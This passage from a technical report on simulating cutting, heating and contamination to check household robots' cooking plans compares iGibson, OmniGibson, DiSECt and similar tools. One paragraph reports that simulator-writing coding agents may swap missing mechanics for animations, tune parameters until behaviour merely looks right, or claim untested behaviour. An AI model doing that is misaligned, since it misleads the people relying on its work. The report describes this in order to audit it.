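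No such fix is available for new dirt. iGibson 2.0 places dust and stain particles when the simulation starts, counts that amount as 100%, and never adds more, so cutting raw chicken doesn't make a knife any dirtier. The rule that updates the simulator's cleanliness field can only remove dirt, although a quick reading of the documentation would suggest that the simulator covers contamination.

AI2-THOR may be the better choice for a rule about burns from hot pans, even though its three temperature values are cruder than iGibson 2.0's. iGibson 2.0 stores a temperature only for the categories that need one, and Li and colleagues consider it unnecessary for most things other than food. A frying pan may therefore have no temperature in iGibson 2.0, but AI2-THOR records that it is hot.

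Slicing is closer to the real action than in AI2-THOR. The sharp edge of a knife has to press on the object with more than a set force. The default is 10 newtons, whether the object is a peach or a pumpkin, unless someone changes it for each. The simulator then replaces the object with two halves, which inherit its temperature and can't be cut again. It doesn't compute how the flesh parts under the blade, which would take a physical model of fracture.

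Even so, the need to bring the blade down in the right place changes what a check can find. Li and colleagues trained simulated robots by trial and error on several tasks, with grasping made easy. The robots learned to soak a towel, clean a shelf and cook meat with 100% success. At slicing fruit, a two-armed humanoid succeeded 15% of the time and a one-armed Fetch robot never did, because the blade has to line up with the fruit. Those controllers date from 2021, and current ones would presumably do better. But in AI2-THOR slicing is a single command, so a check there would not show that it was the hard part of the plan.

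iGibson 2.0 represents liquids as droplets, which taps create, sinks destroy, cups hold and towels soak up. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor, OmniGibson, which simulates liquids as particles that flow, splash and stay where they land. A spilled drink therefore leaves particles on the floor that a checker can look for. The ready-made test for this also has a threshold. By default, an object counts as covered in a substance when at least 50 particles touch it. An operator might want a much lower threshold for cooking oil on a kitchen floor.

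### Checking the heating formula

The iGibson 2.0 paper prints its rule for heating as

$$T_o^{t+1} = T_o^{t}\,\big(1 + \Delta \, r \, (T - T_o^{t})\big)$$

Here $T_o^t$ is the object's temperature at step $t$, $T$ is the temperature of the heat source, $r$ is the heating rate and $\Delta$ is the length of a time step. The formula can't be right as printed, because it multiplies the change by the object's current temperature. Food at 0°C would never warm up, and food below 0°C would get colder. With a heat source at 204°C, a rate of 0.01 and a time step of one second, a chicken leg at −10°C would drop to about −31°C.

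The intended rule is probably

$$T_o^{t+1} = T_o^{t} + \Delta \, r \, (T - T_o^{t})$$

in which the object closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap every second. iGibson's documentation gives no formula to compare. But the source code in OmniGibson's *heat_source_or_sink* defines the heating rate as the fraction of the temperature difference that an object receives per second, which fits the corrected version.

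The BEHAVIOR-1K paper also has an error in its definitions. The text defines an object as on fire when its temperature is above a threshold, but the formula requires the temperature to be at or below it. The formulas for "heated" and "boiled" have the same reversed inequality. The text must be right, since the paper's procedure for setting an object on fire raises its temperature above the threshold.

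Misprints like these don't affect a simulation if the code is correct, but they matter to anyone who reimplements the rule from the paper, perhaps in a lighter checker, or who calculates by hand how long a plan should leave food in the oven.

### An illustration: how long does a chicken leg take?

BEHAVIOR-1K gives 74°C as the temperature at which a chicken leg becomes cooked, and 204°C as the temperature of a toaster oven. Suppose the leg starts at 23°C, which is room temperature in iGibson 2.0, and the heating rate is 0.01 per second. That rate is made up for this illustration. With short time steps, the corrected rule gives

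$$T(t) = 204 - 181\,e^{-rt}$$

The leg reaches 74°C when $e^{-rt} = 130/181 \approx 0.72$, so $rt \approx 0.33$. At $r = 0.01$ per second that takes 33 seconds. (The formula as printed, with the same numbers, gives about 0.7 seconds.)

Nobody roasts a chicken leg in 33 seconds. Changing each of the inputs shows which one is responsible.

| Oven | Threshold | Heating rate per second | Time until "cooked" |
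|---|---|---|---|
| 204°C | 74°C | 0.01 | 33 seconds |
| 180°C | 74°C | 0.01 | 39 seconds |
| 204°C | 63°C | 0.01 | 25 seconds |
| 204°C | 74°C | 0.001 | 5.5 minutes |
| 204°C | 74°C | 0.00014 | 39 minutes |

Sizeable errors in the oven's temperature or the threshold change the simulated cooking time by a few seconds, but an error in the rate changes it by the same factor. A real leg takes about 40 minutes to cook, so a realistic rate would be about 0.00014. A plan that removes the leg after ten minutes passes at a rate of 0.001, because the leg is cooked, but fails at 0.00014, because the leg has only reached about 38°C. Whoever set the rate may have had good reason to set it high, since few people want to simulate 40 minutes of cooking.

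OmniGibson's *temperature* code cools every object towards room temperature while adding heat from any source. If the cooling is proportional to the difference from room temperature and its rate is also 0.01, the leg takes 41 seconds to cook instead of 33. If the cooling rate is more than about 2.5 times the heating rate, the leg levels off below 74°C and never becomes cooked.

The heating rate in this code is a property of the oven, and the routine that computes the heat receives neither the mass of the food nor its category. A chicken leg and a whole turkey that go in at the same temperature therefore warm up identically. If the two have the same threshold, a plan that cooks the turkey for only as long as the leg produces no warning about undercooking.

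Even with a better rate, the simulator would still store only one temperature for the whole leg. A real oven heats from the outside, so the skin passes 74°C while the meat near the bone is still raw. The simulator may therefore record the same temperature for a leg that is 74°C throughout and one that is much hotter at the skin but raw at the bone, just as it didn't distinguish the clean cutting board from the dirty one.

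An operator could choose a heating rate slow enough that the single temperature tracks the temperature at the centre of the leg. The check would then be more cautious about undercooking, the error that makes people ill. But that rate would work only for legs of about that size, and the check would miss skin that burns while the centre is still warming. Representing both the skin and the centre requires separate temperatures for different parts of an object, as in Genesis World's *Temperature grid*.

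### Who decides what can burn

These rules all depend on annotations, which record what each kind of object can do and at what temperature. Of the simulators covered here, BEHAVIOR-1K has the largest set of annotations. It defines 1,000 household activities and covers 2,964 kinds of object, and a person or a program had to decide whether each kind can be cut, cooked or set alight.

People set the cooking temperatures by hand, at 74°C for a chicken leg, 63°C for crab, 58°C for squash and 63°C for a meatball. The meatball temperature is a concern for food safety checks because official US advice is to cook minced beef to 71°C, and a plan that takes meatballs out at 65°C would pass. Food marked as cooked in the simulator may not be safe to eat, so a safety rule should use its own threshold on the temperature field.

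The same goes for burns. BEHAVIOR-1K's default threshold for "heated" is 75°C, but water at 65°C scalds skin within seconds.

The team asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, about eight properties, with questions such as "Can a [object] be cooked?" and "Is a [object] a source of heat?" They used its answers for a property only if, on a sample, GPT-3 disagreed with human annotators less than 10% of the time and had a false-positive rate below 10%. Crowdworkers annotated several other properties, including whether an object can break or catch fire. Five experienced annotators then checked a subset of the results.

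| | Crowdworkers | GPT-3 and other automatic annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Share of recorded properties that are wrong | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| F1 score | 0.912 | 0.930 |

The high accuracy is weak evidence of quality because most objects lack most properties, so an annotator who always answered "no" would also score well. The F1 score is more informative. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recorded properties that are right) and recall (the share of true properties that were recorded). GPT-3's precision of 97.1% and F1 of 0.930 imply a recall of about 89%. The same calculation gives about 86% for the crowdworkers. If these figures all come from the same sample, the dataset's GPT-3 annotations omit roughly one true property in ten, and the crowdworkers' annotations omit roughly one in seven.

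A missing property can make a good plan fail or a bad plan pass. A knife has no effect on a courgette that isn't marked as sliceable, so a good plan to slice it fails. If a tea towel isn't marked as flammable, a plan that leaves it on a burner passes because the towel never catches fire. The published figures are averages over many properties, so they don't show how many flammable objects aren't marked as flammable. An operator can't check thousands of kinds of object by hand, but can check the few dozen that appear in the safety rules.

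Even an object with the right properties may be unable to catch fire because of the simulator's temperature settings. In OmniGibson, an object's temperature moves towards that of its heat source and can't exceed it. The BEHAVIOR-1K paper sets the default temperature for catching fire at 300°C, so a paper towel beside a toaster oven at 204°C will never ignite, whatever the plan. In a real oven, the glowing elements are far hotter than the dial setting. The simulator has a field for fire, but the check still needs the hazard inventory's rule that keeps paper towels away from a running oven.

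Unlike the simpler simulators, OmniGibson lets fire spread. According to OmniGibson's *Object States*, a burning object becomes a heat source and can ignite flammable objects that are close enough. A hot object that isn't burning passes on no heat unless someone has annotated it as a heat source, so a hot pan without that annotation leaves the plastic chopping board under it at room temperature.

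### When ingredients turn into a dish

Baking a pie or blending a smoothie involves changes that a single number can't represent. OmniGibson handles them with transition rules, which are hand-written rules that replace some objects with others when certain conditions hold, without simulating the physical process in between.

OmniGibson's *Transition Rules* describes what happens when the robot switches on a blender. The rule removes everything inside and creates a smoothie if the contents match a recipe, such as strawberries, ice, lemon juice and agave, or "sludge" if they don't.

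Suppose the robot has left a metal spoon in the jug. The rule removes the spoon along with the fruit, and the blender is undamaged. If the spoon prevents a match with the recipe, the result is sludge, and the plan fails because there is no smoothie. The plan should fail, but the reason is misleading. In a repair loop, the language model would receive feedback that the recipe had gone wrong, and might well change the fruit.

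Some baking rules are less strict. OmniGibson's *transition_rules* code has a class of recipes that turn dough into separate items such as bagels. These recipes work even if the baking sheet also holds things that aren't ingredients, such as washing-up liquid. Toppings are optional too. The example in the code lists sesame seeds as a bagel ingredient, but the bagels come out with or without them. A checker therefore can't tell from a finished bagel whether it's safe for a guest with a sesame allergy, and has to look at what was on the sheet before it went into the oven.

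The simulator may also ignore cooking time. A recipe can specify how many heating steps it needs, but one that doesn't will run after a single step. A check for undercooked bagels would then pass any plan that puts the tray in a hot oven, however briefly.

Replacing an object also discards its recorded states. If someone adds a contamination field and the dough becomes contaminated, that information is lost when a recipe replaces the dough. A recipe can specify the new object's states, so whoever adds the field must also make every relevant recipe pass it on.

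Each activity definition in BEHAVIOR-1K can also contain only one instance of each liquid or powder, however many containers it is in. In the paper's example, orange juice can't be partly hot and partly cold. Fresh and spoiled milk would have the same problem unless somebody defined them as two substances.

A rule can still be the right tool despite these omissions. A plan that never puts the dough in the oven, or never switches the oven on, produces no bagels, and the check detects this with little computation. The check can never cover people, because BEHAVIOR-1K leaves out activities that involve other people or live animals. The child near the hot pan is therefore missing, as in AI2-THOR.

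### Test the installed version

The documentation doesn't fully settle what counts as a cut. The BEHAVIOR-1K paper says that slicing requires a force above a threshold, 10 newtons by default. A page on BEHAVIOR's website also says that sufficient force is needed, but the OmniGibson page on transition rules says only that an active slicing tool must touch the object. The difference matters for safety because, if touch is enough, a knife that brushes a loaf on its way to the drawer cuts it in half.

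The pages also describe washing machines differently. On one page, the machine removes every stain, while on another it removes dirt only if the right solvent is present. A comment in the published source code refers to the main branch as separate, so the online code may differ from what an operator has installed.

OmniGibson has global settings that must be on for object states and transition rules to work. With the rules off, a robot can press a knife into an onion without slicing it. An object may also lack a state because its 3D model doesn't include the data that state needs, which is common with imported objects.

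Running tests is quicker than reconciling the pages. The operator can save the whole scene description before and after each test below and list every field that changed.

| Test | What the result reveals |
|---|---|
| Heat a chicken leg from 23°C and log its temperature each second | The effective heating rate, with any cooling included |
| Repeat it with a leg at −10°C | Whether the code contains the misprinted formula |
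| Repeat it with a whole turkey | Whether size has any effect |
| Tilt a full mug to 80 degrees, then to 100 | When it spills, and whether a puddle remains |
| Brush an onion with the side of a knife | Whether contact alone counts as slicing |
| Slice an apple, then move the pieces | Whether the old apple still appears in the scene |
| Drop a glass | Whether the pieces are objects that a rule can refer to |
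| Bake dough with a plastic lid on the tray | Whether recipes disregard foreign objects |

All eight should take an afternoon at most. They need repeating after every upgrade, because a new default heating rate can make a failed plan pass even if the plan and safety rules haven't changed.

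## Decide whether to simulate the physics of cutting and heating

Some simulators compute physical details that flags, thresholds and transition rules leave out, such as how hard an onion pushes back on the blade or how warm the meat is next to the bone. These simulators need more computing time, and someone has to measure the food's properties. The added physics doesn't help with most hazards in the inventory. For example, a rule about a knife within a child's reach depends on the positions of the knife and the child, regardless of how the onion was cut. The physics matters mainly for checking whether the blade slips, whether the robot pushes too hard, and whether the centre of the food is cooked.

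### Why cutting is hard for a rigid-body engine

A half-cut onion is neither one rigid body nor two, because its top has separated while its bottom is still joined. The cut also creates two new surfaces, which rub against the blade and can touch each other again after the blade leaves.

The force on the knife depends on the blade's sharpness and speed, the toughness of the food and the direction of the cut. Drawing the blade sideways while pressing down takes less force, because the knife spreads the same work over a longer path.

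### DiSECt: springs that weaken

Recent papers on robotic cutting still compare their simulators with the one in *DiSECt* (Heiden, Macklin and colleagues, 2021). It uses the finite element method, dividing an object into small tetrahedra and computing the forces between them.

1. The user supplies a 3D mesh of the food and the surface along which the knife will cut it.
2. Before the simulation starts, the program duplicates every tetrahedron that this surface crosses, so that each side of the cut has its own copy. It ties the two sides together with springs.
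3. In each time step, a hundred-thousandth of a second, the program computes the knife's force $f$ on the springs it touches and reduces their stiffness $k$ according to $k' = k - \gamma \lVert f \rVert$, where $\gamma$ sets how easily the food gives way.
4. When a spring's stiffness reaches zero, the food has separated at that point.

The program can also compute how the simulated force changes with each parameter. An optimiser uses this to adjust the parameters until the simulated force curve matches a measured one. All the springs can share a few parameters, or each can have its own, which meant 1,737 values in one experiment.

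In an extended version of *DiSECt*, Heiden, Macklin and colleagues (2022) scanned an apple, a peeled banana and a cucumber, cut them with a robot arm and measured the force on the knife. Before calibration, the simulator's average error was 61% of the mean force for the apple, 49% for the banana and 23% for the cucumber. Calibration reduced these errors to 8%, 16% and 5%.

The team had calibrated the simulator on those same cuts, so the low errors show only that it can fit a known curve. Predicting new cuts was harder. In one test, which used a commercial simulator as the reference, they calibrated on the first 0.4 seconds of a cut through an apple and then simulated 0.9 seconds of it. With separate parameters for each spring, the average error rose from 0.3 to 5.9 newtons, because the knife hadn't reached the lower springs during calibration.

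They also transferred parameters between differently shaped pieces of the same food. Across 16 such transfers, the reported error varied more than seventyfold. They define these errors as fractions of the mean force, which would make the error for one pair of real potatoes nearly as large as the mean force. But they also call that transfer a close fit, so the figures may be percentages. Even then, the error in the worst case, from a cylinder of cucumber to a sphere, would be two-thirds of the mean force. Because every transfer was within one food, the results don't show whether an apple's parameters would work for a potato.

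The simulator worked better for choosing a new motion. Starting from parameters fitted to a vertical cut, it produced a slicing motion for each fruit that lowered the mean force on the real knife by 43% to 47%. This is good evidence that it can identify the gentler of two motions, but checking a plan against a force limit requires predicting the force in newtons.

DiSECt can't show a blade slipping off the food. The user sets the cutting surface and the knife's path in advance, and the program holds the bottom of the food in place. (For the slicing motions on the real robot, the team used superglue.)

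Simulating one second of cutting took 30 seconds on a 2018 graphics card, while the commercial simulator took more than 32 hours per cut on four processors. Calibration takes much longer than a single run, since each round of adjustment takes 90 seconds and 300 rounds take seven and a half hours.

### Particles that remember which side they are on

Most of the newer cutting simulators use the material point method, which represents food as particles that carry mass, velocity and deformation. In each time step, the program adds up the mass and momentum of nearby particles at the points of a grid, computes the motion there and passes the new velocities back to the particles. No mesh has to split, so a cut can go anywhere. But particles on opposite sides of a thin cut may share a grid point, which makes the two halves move together again once the knife has gone.

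*BladeMaster* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by labelling particles. For each cut, a particle is labelled 0 until the blade passes it, then 1 or 2 for the side it ends up on. Particles on opposite sides of a cut can push against each other but no longer share motion through the grid. In one test, a simulated arm cut a slice from a cylinder, withdrew the knife and lifted the slice with it. Without the labels, the slice dragged the surrounding material up too.

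The knife in BladeMaster can also move freely. In one test, a tilted knife fell onto a soft block, which turned the knife and bent the path of the cut. With a blunter setting, the knife didn't get through. A check for slipping needs this behaviour. However, the simulated food separates only where the blade has passed, so the simulator can't reproduce a hard squash splitting ahead of the knife and letting it lurch forward.

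The team compared the simulated force with the force measured during one vertical cut through a real banana. They call the two comparable in magnitude but give no error figure. Averaging 20 runs, or using 64 times as many particles, brought the simulation closer to the measurements.

In its other examples, BladeMaster took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds to simulate each second on a recent graphics card, using fewer than 9,000 particles. The banana test suggests that to get an accurate force, an operator would need finer or repeated runs, which take longer.

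Feng and Luan (2026), in *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics*, simulate another part of the slipping problem: the gripper holds the knife only by friction, so a strong enough push from the food knocks it loose. In their model, stress can also open cracks near the blade. A time step takes roughly ten times as long as in a comparable rigid-body simulation. They demonstrate cuts through jelly, tofu, wax and peanut brittle, but they don't compare the forces with measurements. A check could therefore use the simulator to explore how a knife might slip, but not to rule out slipping.

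### Simulated bone that is softer than tofu

A robot can learn to cut from a simulator whose forces are badly wrong. *Towards Automated Chicken Deboning via Learning-based Dynamically-Adaptive 6-DoF Multi-Material Cutting* (Yang, Hu and Ravichandar, 2025) trained a policy to pass a knife between the bones of a chicken's shoulder. Its material parameters imply a Young's modulus (a measure of stiffness) of 100 pascals for meat and 800 for bone, compared with 200,000 for Feng and Luan's tofu and billions for real bone.

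The policy still worked fairly often because it only had to detect that bone resists more than meat. The team reduced each force component to eleven levels, which hid most of the error in its absolute size.

| | Fixed path | Learned, without force sensing | Learned, with force sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 50 cuts | 20% | 54% | 80% |
| Clay and sand model, 20 cuts | 5% | 35% | 75% |
| Real chicken | 10% | not tested | 50% |

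The percentages are the share of cuts that avoided the bone. The simulator ranked the methods correctly, which is what its designers needed. But an operator who relied on its success rate would have expected bone damage in one cut out of five, when the actual rate was one in two.

In *DexNinja*, Lou, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine tens of real demonstrations with hundreds of simulated ones to reach more than 60% success at slicing food. They warn that small errors in contact, friction or elasticity quickly compound during a cut. Both robots have sensors that let them react to the food as they cut it. A plan check has to finish before the knife touches anything, so the same errors matter more.

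### Heat inside a solid

To compute a core temperature, a simulator has to solve the equation for heat inside a solid:

$$\rho c\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial t} = \nabla \cdot (k \nabla T)$$

where $T$ is the temperature at each point, $\rho$ the density, $c$ the heat needed to warm a kilogram by one degree, and $k$ the conductivity. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, and each place warms according to how much more heat flows in than out. The simulator also needs a rule for the surface, usually that heat enters in proportion to the difference between the oven and the surface.

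Suppose a ball of minced beef at 5°C is put in water at 95°C, its surface reaches the water's temperature at once, and $k/\rho c$ is $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ m²/s, a typical value for meat. The target is 71°C, the temperature recommended in the US for minced beef.

| Diameter | Average temperature reaches 71°C | Centre at that moment | Centre reaches 71°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | after 4.4 minutes | 24°C | after 10.5 minutes |
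| 8 cm | after 17.5 minutes | 24°C | after 42 minutes |

A simulator that stores only the ball's average temperature will pass a plan that takes the smaller ball out after five minutes, when its centre is at 30°C. Doubling the diameter quadruples all the heating times, so no single heating rate for the water can give the right times for both sizes.

An oven is more complicated to simulate because of evaporation. The review *Advanced Red Meat Cooking Technologies and Their Effect on Engineering and Quality* explains that water moves towards the surface of the meat and evaporates there. This cools the surface, so a model that leaves out evaporation predicts that the meat is done sooner than it really is, and plans that undercook it can pass the check. In a frying pan, most of the change happens in the layer of meat close to the hot surface. *Large-strain anisotropic behavior of meat during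 cooking* describes a model of a burger that divides this layer more finely than the rest.

Food engineers have tested such models against real food. In *An Integrated Model of Heat Transfer in Meat Products during Multistage Operations*, Feyissa and Frosch (2023) modelled a pork loin through drying, smoking, steam cooking, and cooling with water and then air. Their predictions agreed well with temperatures measured in industrial production. *Finite Element Method for Freezing and Thawing Industrial Food Processes*, a review, describes a thawing model for packed peas, spinach cubes and grilled aubergines. Its largest errors in core temperature were between 0.5 and 1.7°C, though the result also depended on how finely the researchers divided the food in the model.

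Errors of that size would be acceptable in a kitchen if the safety rule included a margin of a few degrees. But the pork model describes a controlled factory process, and a household robot has less information about its oven and the size of its roast.

The heat calculation can run outside the robot simulator. A short program can divide a roughly round piece of food into a few dozen shells and compute the temperature of each in well under a second. It takes the cooking time from the plan and the food's size from the robot's cameras. The checker then compares the temperature at the centre with the safe temperature. This calculation is probably more useful for the effort it takes than any other physical detail in this section.

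### When the cut looks right and the force is wrong

Heiden and colleagues compared DiSECt with the commercial simulator on the shape of the food as well as the force. Calibration reduced the average distance between the mesh points and their reference positions from 1.55 mm to 1.29 mm, and the average force error from 28.4 newtons to 0.5. Someone watching the uncalibrated cut would have seen little wrong with it, even though the force was far off.

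The shape was nearly right because the team had already entered the stiffness and density of a potato. Values like these are easy to find but aren't always consistent. DiSECt uses a Young's modulus of about 3,000 pascals for banana, while BladeMaster uses 400,000, roughly 130 times as much. Part of the difference may come from ripeness or from how each simulator models the flesh. But an operator who entered one paper's banana value in another simulator could be wrong by two orders of magnitude.

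Blade sharpness is harder to look up. BladeMaster represents it with a number $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, and the work the blade must do before a particle gives way is proportional to $(1-\zeta)/\zeta$. The banana test used 0.9, and lowering that to 0.8 makes the required work 2.25 times as large. An operator can't determine $\zeta$ by inspecting a kitchen knife, and has to find it by cutting something and measuring the force.

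Researchers sometimes choose parameters for their visible effect. Feng and Luan say they gave sand a low stiffness so that it flows "in a granular-looking way", and their simulated peanut brittle is only a third as stiff as DiSECt's apple. *Latent Space Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Material Estimation in Food Fracture Simulation* (2026) takes a related approach, automatically searching for parameters that make simulated food break with the desired features, without using any measured forces. Parameters chosen this way can be good enough for an animation or for varied training data, but they don't justify a force limit.

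This problem is more pressing now that coding agents make detailed simulators much easier to build. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 write 25 simulators for tasks such as pouring wine, mixing food and washing dishes. With simple prompting, such agents may replace missing mechanics with animations, adjust parameters until the behaviour looks right, or report behaviour they never tested.

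Aggarwal and Welleck therefore had four other agents audit each simulator over three rounds, rerunning its experiments and trying to break it. They also added physical tests. For example, the simulated wine bottle empties at the rate other researchers measured for a real one. Only one of the 18 earlier benchmarks in their comparison had checked simulated quantities against real measurements.

For any cutting simulator, an operator should ask for a force curve from a real cut that wasn't used to calibrate it, preferably through a different piece of the same food. Without one, it's safer to run the plan over the whole plausible range of stiffness, sharpness and friction, and accept it only if it passes throughout. If the range is wide, many plans will fail, which at least makes the uncertainty visible.

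### Choosing hazard by hazard

| Safety question | Physics the check needs | What someone must measure | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the knife within a child's reach? | None | Positions | None needed |
| Did the knife touch raw chicken before the salad? | None | What touched what | None needed |
| Does the arm tip a pan? | Rigid bodies | Shapes, masses, friction | None needed |
| Does the blade slip? | A freely moving knife and food that can roll | Friction, stiffness, sharpness | Clamp the food |
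| Does the robot push too hard? | A calibrated cutting force | A force curve for that food and knife | A force limit that stops the arm |
| Is the centre cooked? | The heat equation | Size, starting temperature, heat transfer at the surface | A probe thermometer |

Simulating cutting in more detail doesn't help detect contamination between the chicken and the salad, because the particles in these cutting simulators carry no bacteria. A detailed simulator could also track contamination, much as the water in Aggarwal and Welleck's dishwashing simulator carries dirt and detergent from place to place.

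Running time matters most in a repair loop, where a planner may try many versions of the same cut. PRoC3S, for example, may draw 1,000 samples. If each included a two-second cut, DiSECt would need almost 17 hours to simulate them on the hardware in its paper, and BladeMaster would need 10 to 20 minutes at its coarse settings. It makes sense to run the quick tests first and simulate the cut in detail only for plans that pass.

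The alternatives in the last column often work better than simulation because they deal with the actual food on the board. The robot in *A Perception-Manipulation Robotics System for Food Cutting* (2026) has a wrist force sensor and a cutting board with a vise that holds the food tightly. With a vise, the plan check only has to confirm that the robot clamps the food before cutting, and a flag can represent that.

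*Periodic robust robotic rock chop via virtual model control* (2025) describes a robot that chops with a rocking knife. The team tested the motion in simulation but tuned the forces on the real robot, because contact forces during cutting are hard to model. They also found a single setting that pressed hard enough that differences between vegetables had little effect. The robot therefore doesn't need to measure each vegetable, but it presses noticeably harder than necessary on spring onions and cucumbers. It also applies excess force to anything else under the blade.

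## Use objects supplied by the user or rebuilt from a robot's cameras

To check plans for a particular kitchen, an operator needs models of its objects in the simulator. These may come from a manufacturer's 3D file, a public collection or the robot's cameras. Each is usually a visual mesh, a surface of small triangles with an image wrapped around it.

### What a 3D file leaves out

A visual mesh contains little beyond what is needed to draw an object, such as an onion. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RFW-W* that it doesn't specify the object's real size, collision shape, mass, friction or how a robot can interact with it. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) adds two more missing properties: stable resting poses and, for objects like cupboards, joints.

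| Missing data | Usual way to fill the gap | What can go wrong in a plan check |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A language model's estimate, or a depth camera | An oversized mug blocks a clear path |
| Collision mesh | Software splits the mesh into simple pieces | A bowl becomes a solid lump that holds nothing |
| Mass and friction | A guess from pictures, or a measurement | A grip holds in simulation and slips in reality |
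| Joints | Software detects the moving parts | A refrigerator door opens with no effort, or never |
| Affordances | A language model picks skills from a list | The robot can't slice an onion that isn't marked as sliceable |
| Cut, cooked and broken versions | Usually nothing | The onion stays whole after SliceObject |

Even placing the objects can take manual work. For *MesaTask*, Hao, Liang and colleagues (2025) built about 10,700 simulated tabletops by matching objects in pictures to 3D models from a library. The automatic layouts contained duplicates and objects that were the wrong size, overlapped or floated. Twenty annotators corrected them by hand, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each table of roughly 15 objects.

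### How Holodeck imports an object into AI2-THOR

Holodeck, which Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *HOLODECK*, describe, furnishes rooms in AI2-THOR from a written request. It draws on a library of 51,464 assets, most of them from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models. Each Objaverse model goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 with vision looks at the object from four sides. It records a category, a description, the dimensions, volume, mass and materials, and which side is the front. It also answers four yes/no questions about whether the object belongs on the ceiling, on a wall, on the floor or on another object.
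2. The software converts the file to a mesh format that loads quickly and simplifies the mesh.
3. It generates points on the surface, which AI2-THOR uses to work out whether the robot can see the object.
4. It splits the mesh into simpler convex pieces, shapes without hollows or holes, which serve as the collision mesh.
5. It compresses the surface images and the file.

When a room needs an onion, a language model writes a description and a size, and Holodeck picks the asset with the highest score:

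$$M = 100\,V + T - 10\,S$$

$V$ measures how well pictures of the asset match the description, $T$ measures how well the two descriptions match, and $S$ is the average difference in dimensions. The same pipeline accepts any 3D object, including one that another program generated.

These steps don't record whether the object can be cut, cooked or broken, and they don't make a second version of it. That did no harm in Holodeck's own experiments, where robots learned to find objects in unfamiliar rooms, but it matters a great deal when checking a cooking plan.

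### An onion with nothing to turn into

AI2-THOR slices an apple by replacing it with ready-made pieces, but an onion model supplied by the user has no such pieces. The simulator can reject the SliceObject action, and the check then fails a good plan. It can instead change the onion's label from whole to sliced and leave the model itself unchanged.

This gap is harder to fill than the others in the table. An operator who notices a wrong mass can correct it by changing one number, but a sliced onion requires a set of new objects, each with its own collision mesh, mass and affordances. Object states also combine, so an onion that may be whole or sliced, raw or cooked, and clean or dirty has $2^3 = 8$ versions, though some can share a shape and differ only in the surface image.

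Bigger libraries don't solve the problem by themselves. RFW-W contains just over a million assets, of which 524,611 are rigid, 402,410 have joints and 83,365 are soft. It also divides rigid objects into parts, so a pan's handle and base can have different materials. But these parts follow how an object is built, so an onion isn't divided where a knife will cut it.

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay et al., 2026) converts AI2-THOR's scenes and objects, along with many objects from Objaverse, for use in MuJoCo, Isaac Sim and ManiSkill. Its eight benchmark tasks cover navigation, picking up, placing, opening and closing, but not cutting or cooking. An apple converted from AI2-THOR presumably can no longer be sliced, because the AI2-THOR command that swaps the whole apple for slices is not part of the 3D model.

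The simplest workaround is to use a similar food that comes with the simulator, if there is one. The simulator's tomato may not look quite like the real one on the counter, but it can be sliced.

Otherwise someone has to make the second version, such as a sliced onion. Weng and colleagues generate their rigid assets by having a language model write a description, an image model draw it and another model turn the drawing into a 3D mesh. The same steps could probably produce the sliced onion, and a short rule could replace the whole onion with it. An operator would still need to check that the slices are separate objects and that together they weigh as much as the whole onion. That seems manageable for the few dozen foods in one household.

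### Solid bowls and filled-in handles

The other gaps are easier to miss because the simulation still runs. Most robot simulators compute contact between convex shapes, so they have to approximate anything with a hollow or a hole. In *I2CD*, Wang, Merz Hoffmeister and colleagues (2026) loaded 127 generated meshes into four physics engines. By default, MuJoCo, PyBullet and Isaac Sim replaced every movable object with its convex hull, the smallest convex shape that encloses it. Only Isaac Sim logged a warning. For about 60% of the objects, the hull differed substantially from the original mesh.

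The team also ran trials with a real arm and 20 household objects crowded on a table. The arm had to pick up each object and put it down elsewhere, using a simulated copy of the table to plan its movements. Only 5 of 100 trials succeeded when the simulation used a single hull for each object, compared with 85 or 90, depending on the method, when it used several convex pieces.

A trial counted as a failure if the planner found no route, which the paper attributes to the hulls blocking grasps and approach paths. In a plan check, these failures would therefore mostly be false alarms. All the trials used one table, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but a drop from 90% to 5% is unlikely to be due to chance.

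PyBullet has a setting that keeps an object's exact shape instead of using its hull, but two loose objects with this setting never register contact with each other. A robot could push a pan through a glass, and the plan would still pass the check.

*Empart* (2025) notes that a hull is enough for avoiding an object, but manipulation needs accurate detail wherever contact occurs. If a robot carries a tray past a vase, the simulator can use the vase's hull, which adds a small safety margin. Lifting a jug by its handle requires a more detailed shape, because a hull would fill the gap where the gripper's finger should go.

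*FACT* (2026) describes a repair for that case. An AI agent measures how much of the space needed for a task has been filled in, then changes how the software divides the object into pieces. For example, splitting a handle into two supports and a bridge keeps the opening free. But using more pieces can cause new errors. *Scalable Real2Sim* (2025) warns that overlapping pieces may create contact points inside an object, and that gaps between pieces can distort the contact pressure in some simulators.

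The joint behind a handle also needs realistic resistance. In *Real-IKEA*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated drawers with 83 real IKEA handles and knobs at three levels of resistance. A simple pinch and pull opened every drawer at the lowest level and none at the highest. At the middle level, it opened 10% of the drawers with knobs and none of those with finger-pulls. If an operator imports a drawer and leaves its resistance near zero, almost any plan to open it will pass in simulation.

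Xu and colleagues also argue that accurate collision meshes let robots discover sturdier grips, such as hooking a finger through the handle. They illustrate this with pictures of a trained policy but give no success rates for coarse versus accurate meshes, so their results are stronger evidence about resistance than about shape.

Getting joints right across a large collection is also difficult. Kim and colleagues tested whether the moving parts in their scenes could move through their intended range. The pass rate was 99.1% in hand-built scenes but only 65.2% in the most varied set, which a language model had helped lay out.

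### Rebuilding objects from one picture

A robot that photographs a counter sees only the front of the objects on it, so software has to guess the shape of the back. Nolte, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Is Single-View Mesh Reconstruction Ready for Robotics?*, tested 13 models that do this. They allowed a surface error of 5 mm because checking safety in simulation, one of the uses they had in mind, doesn't require a perfect copy.

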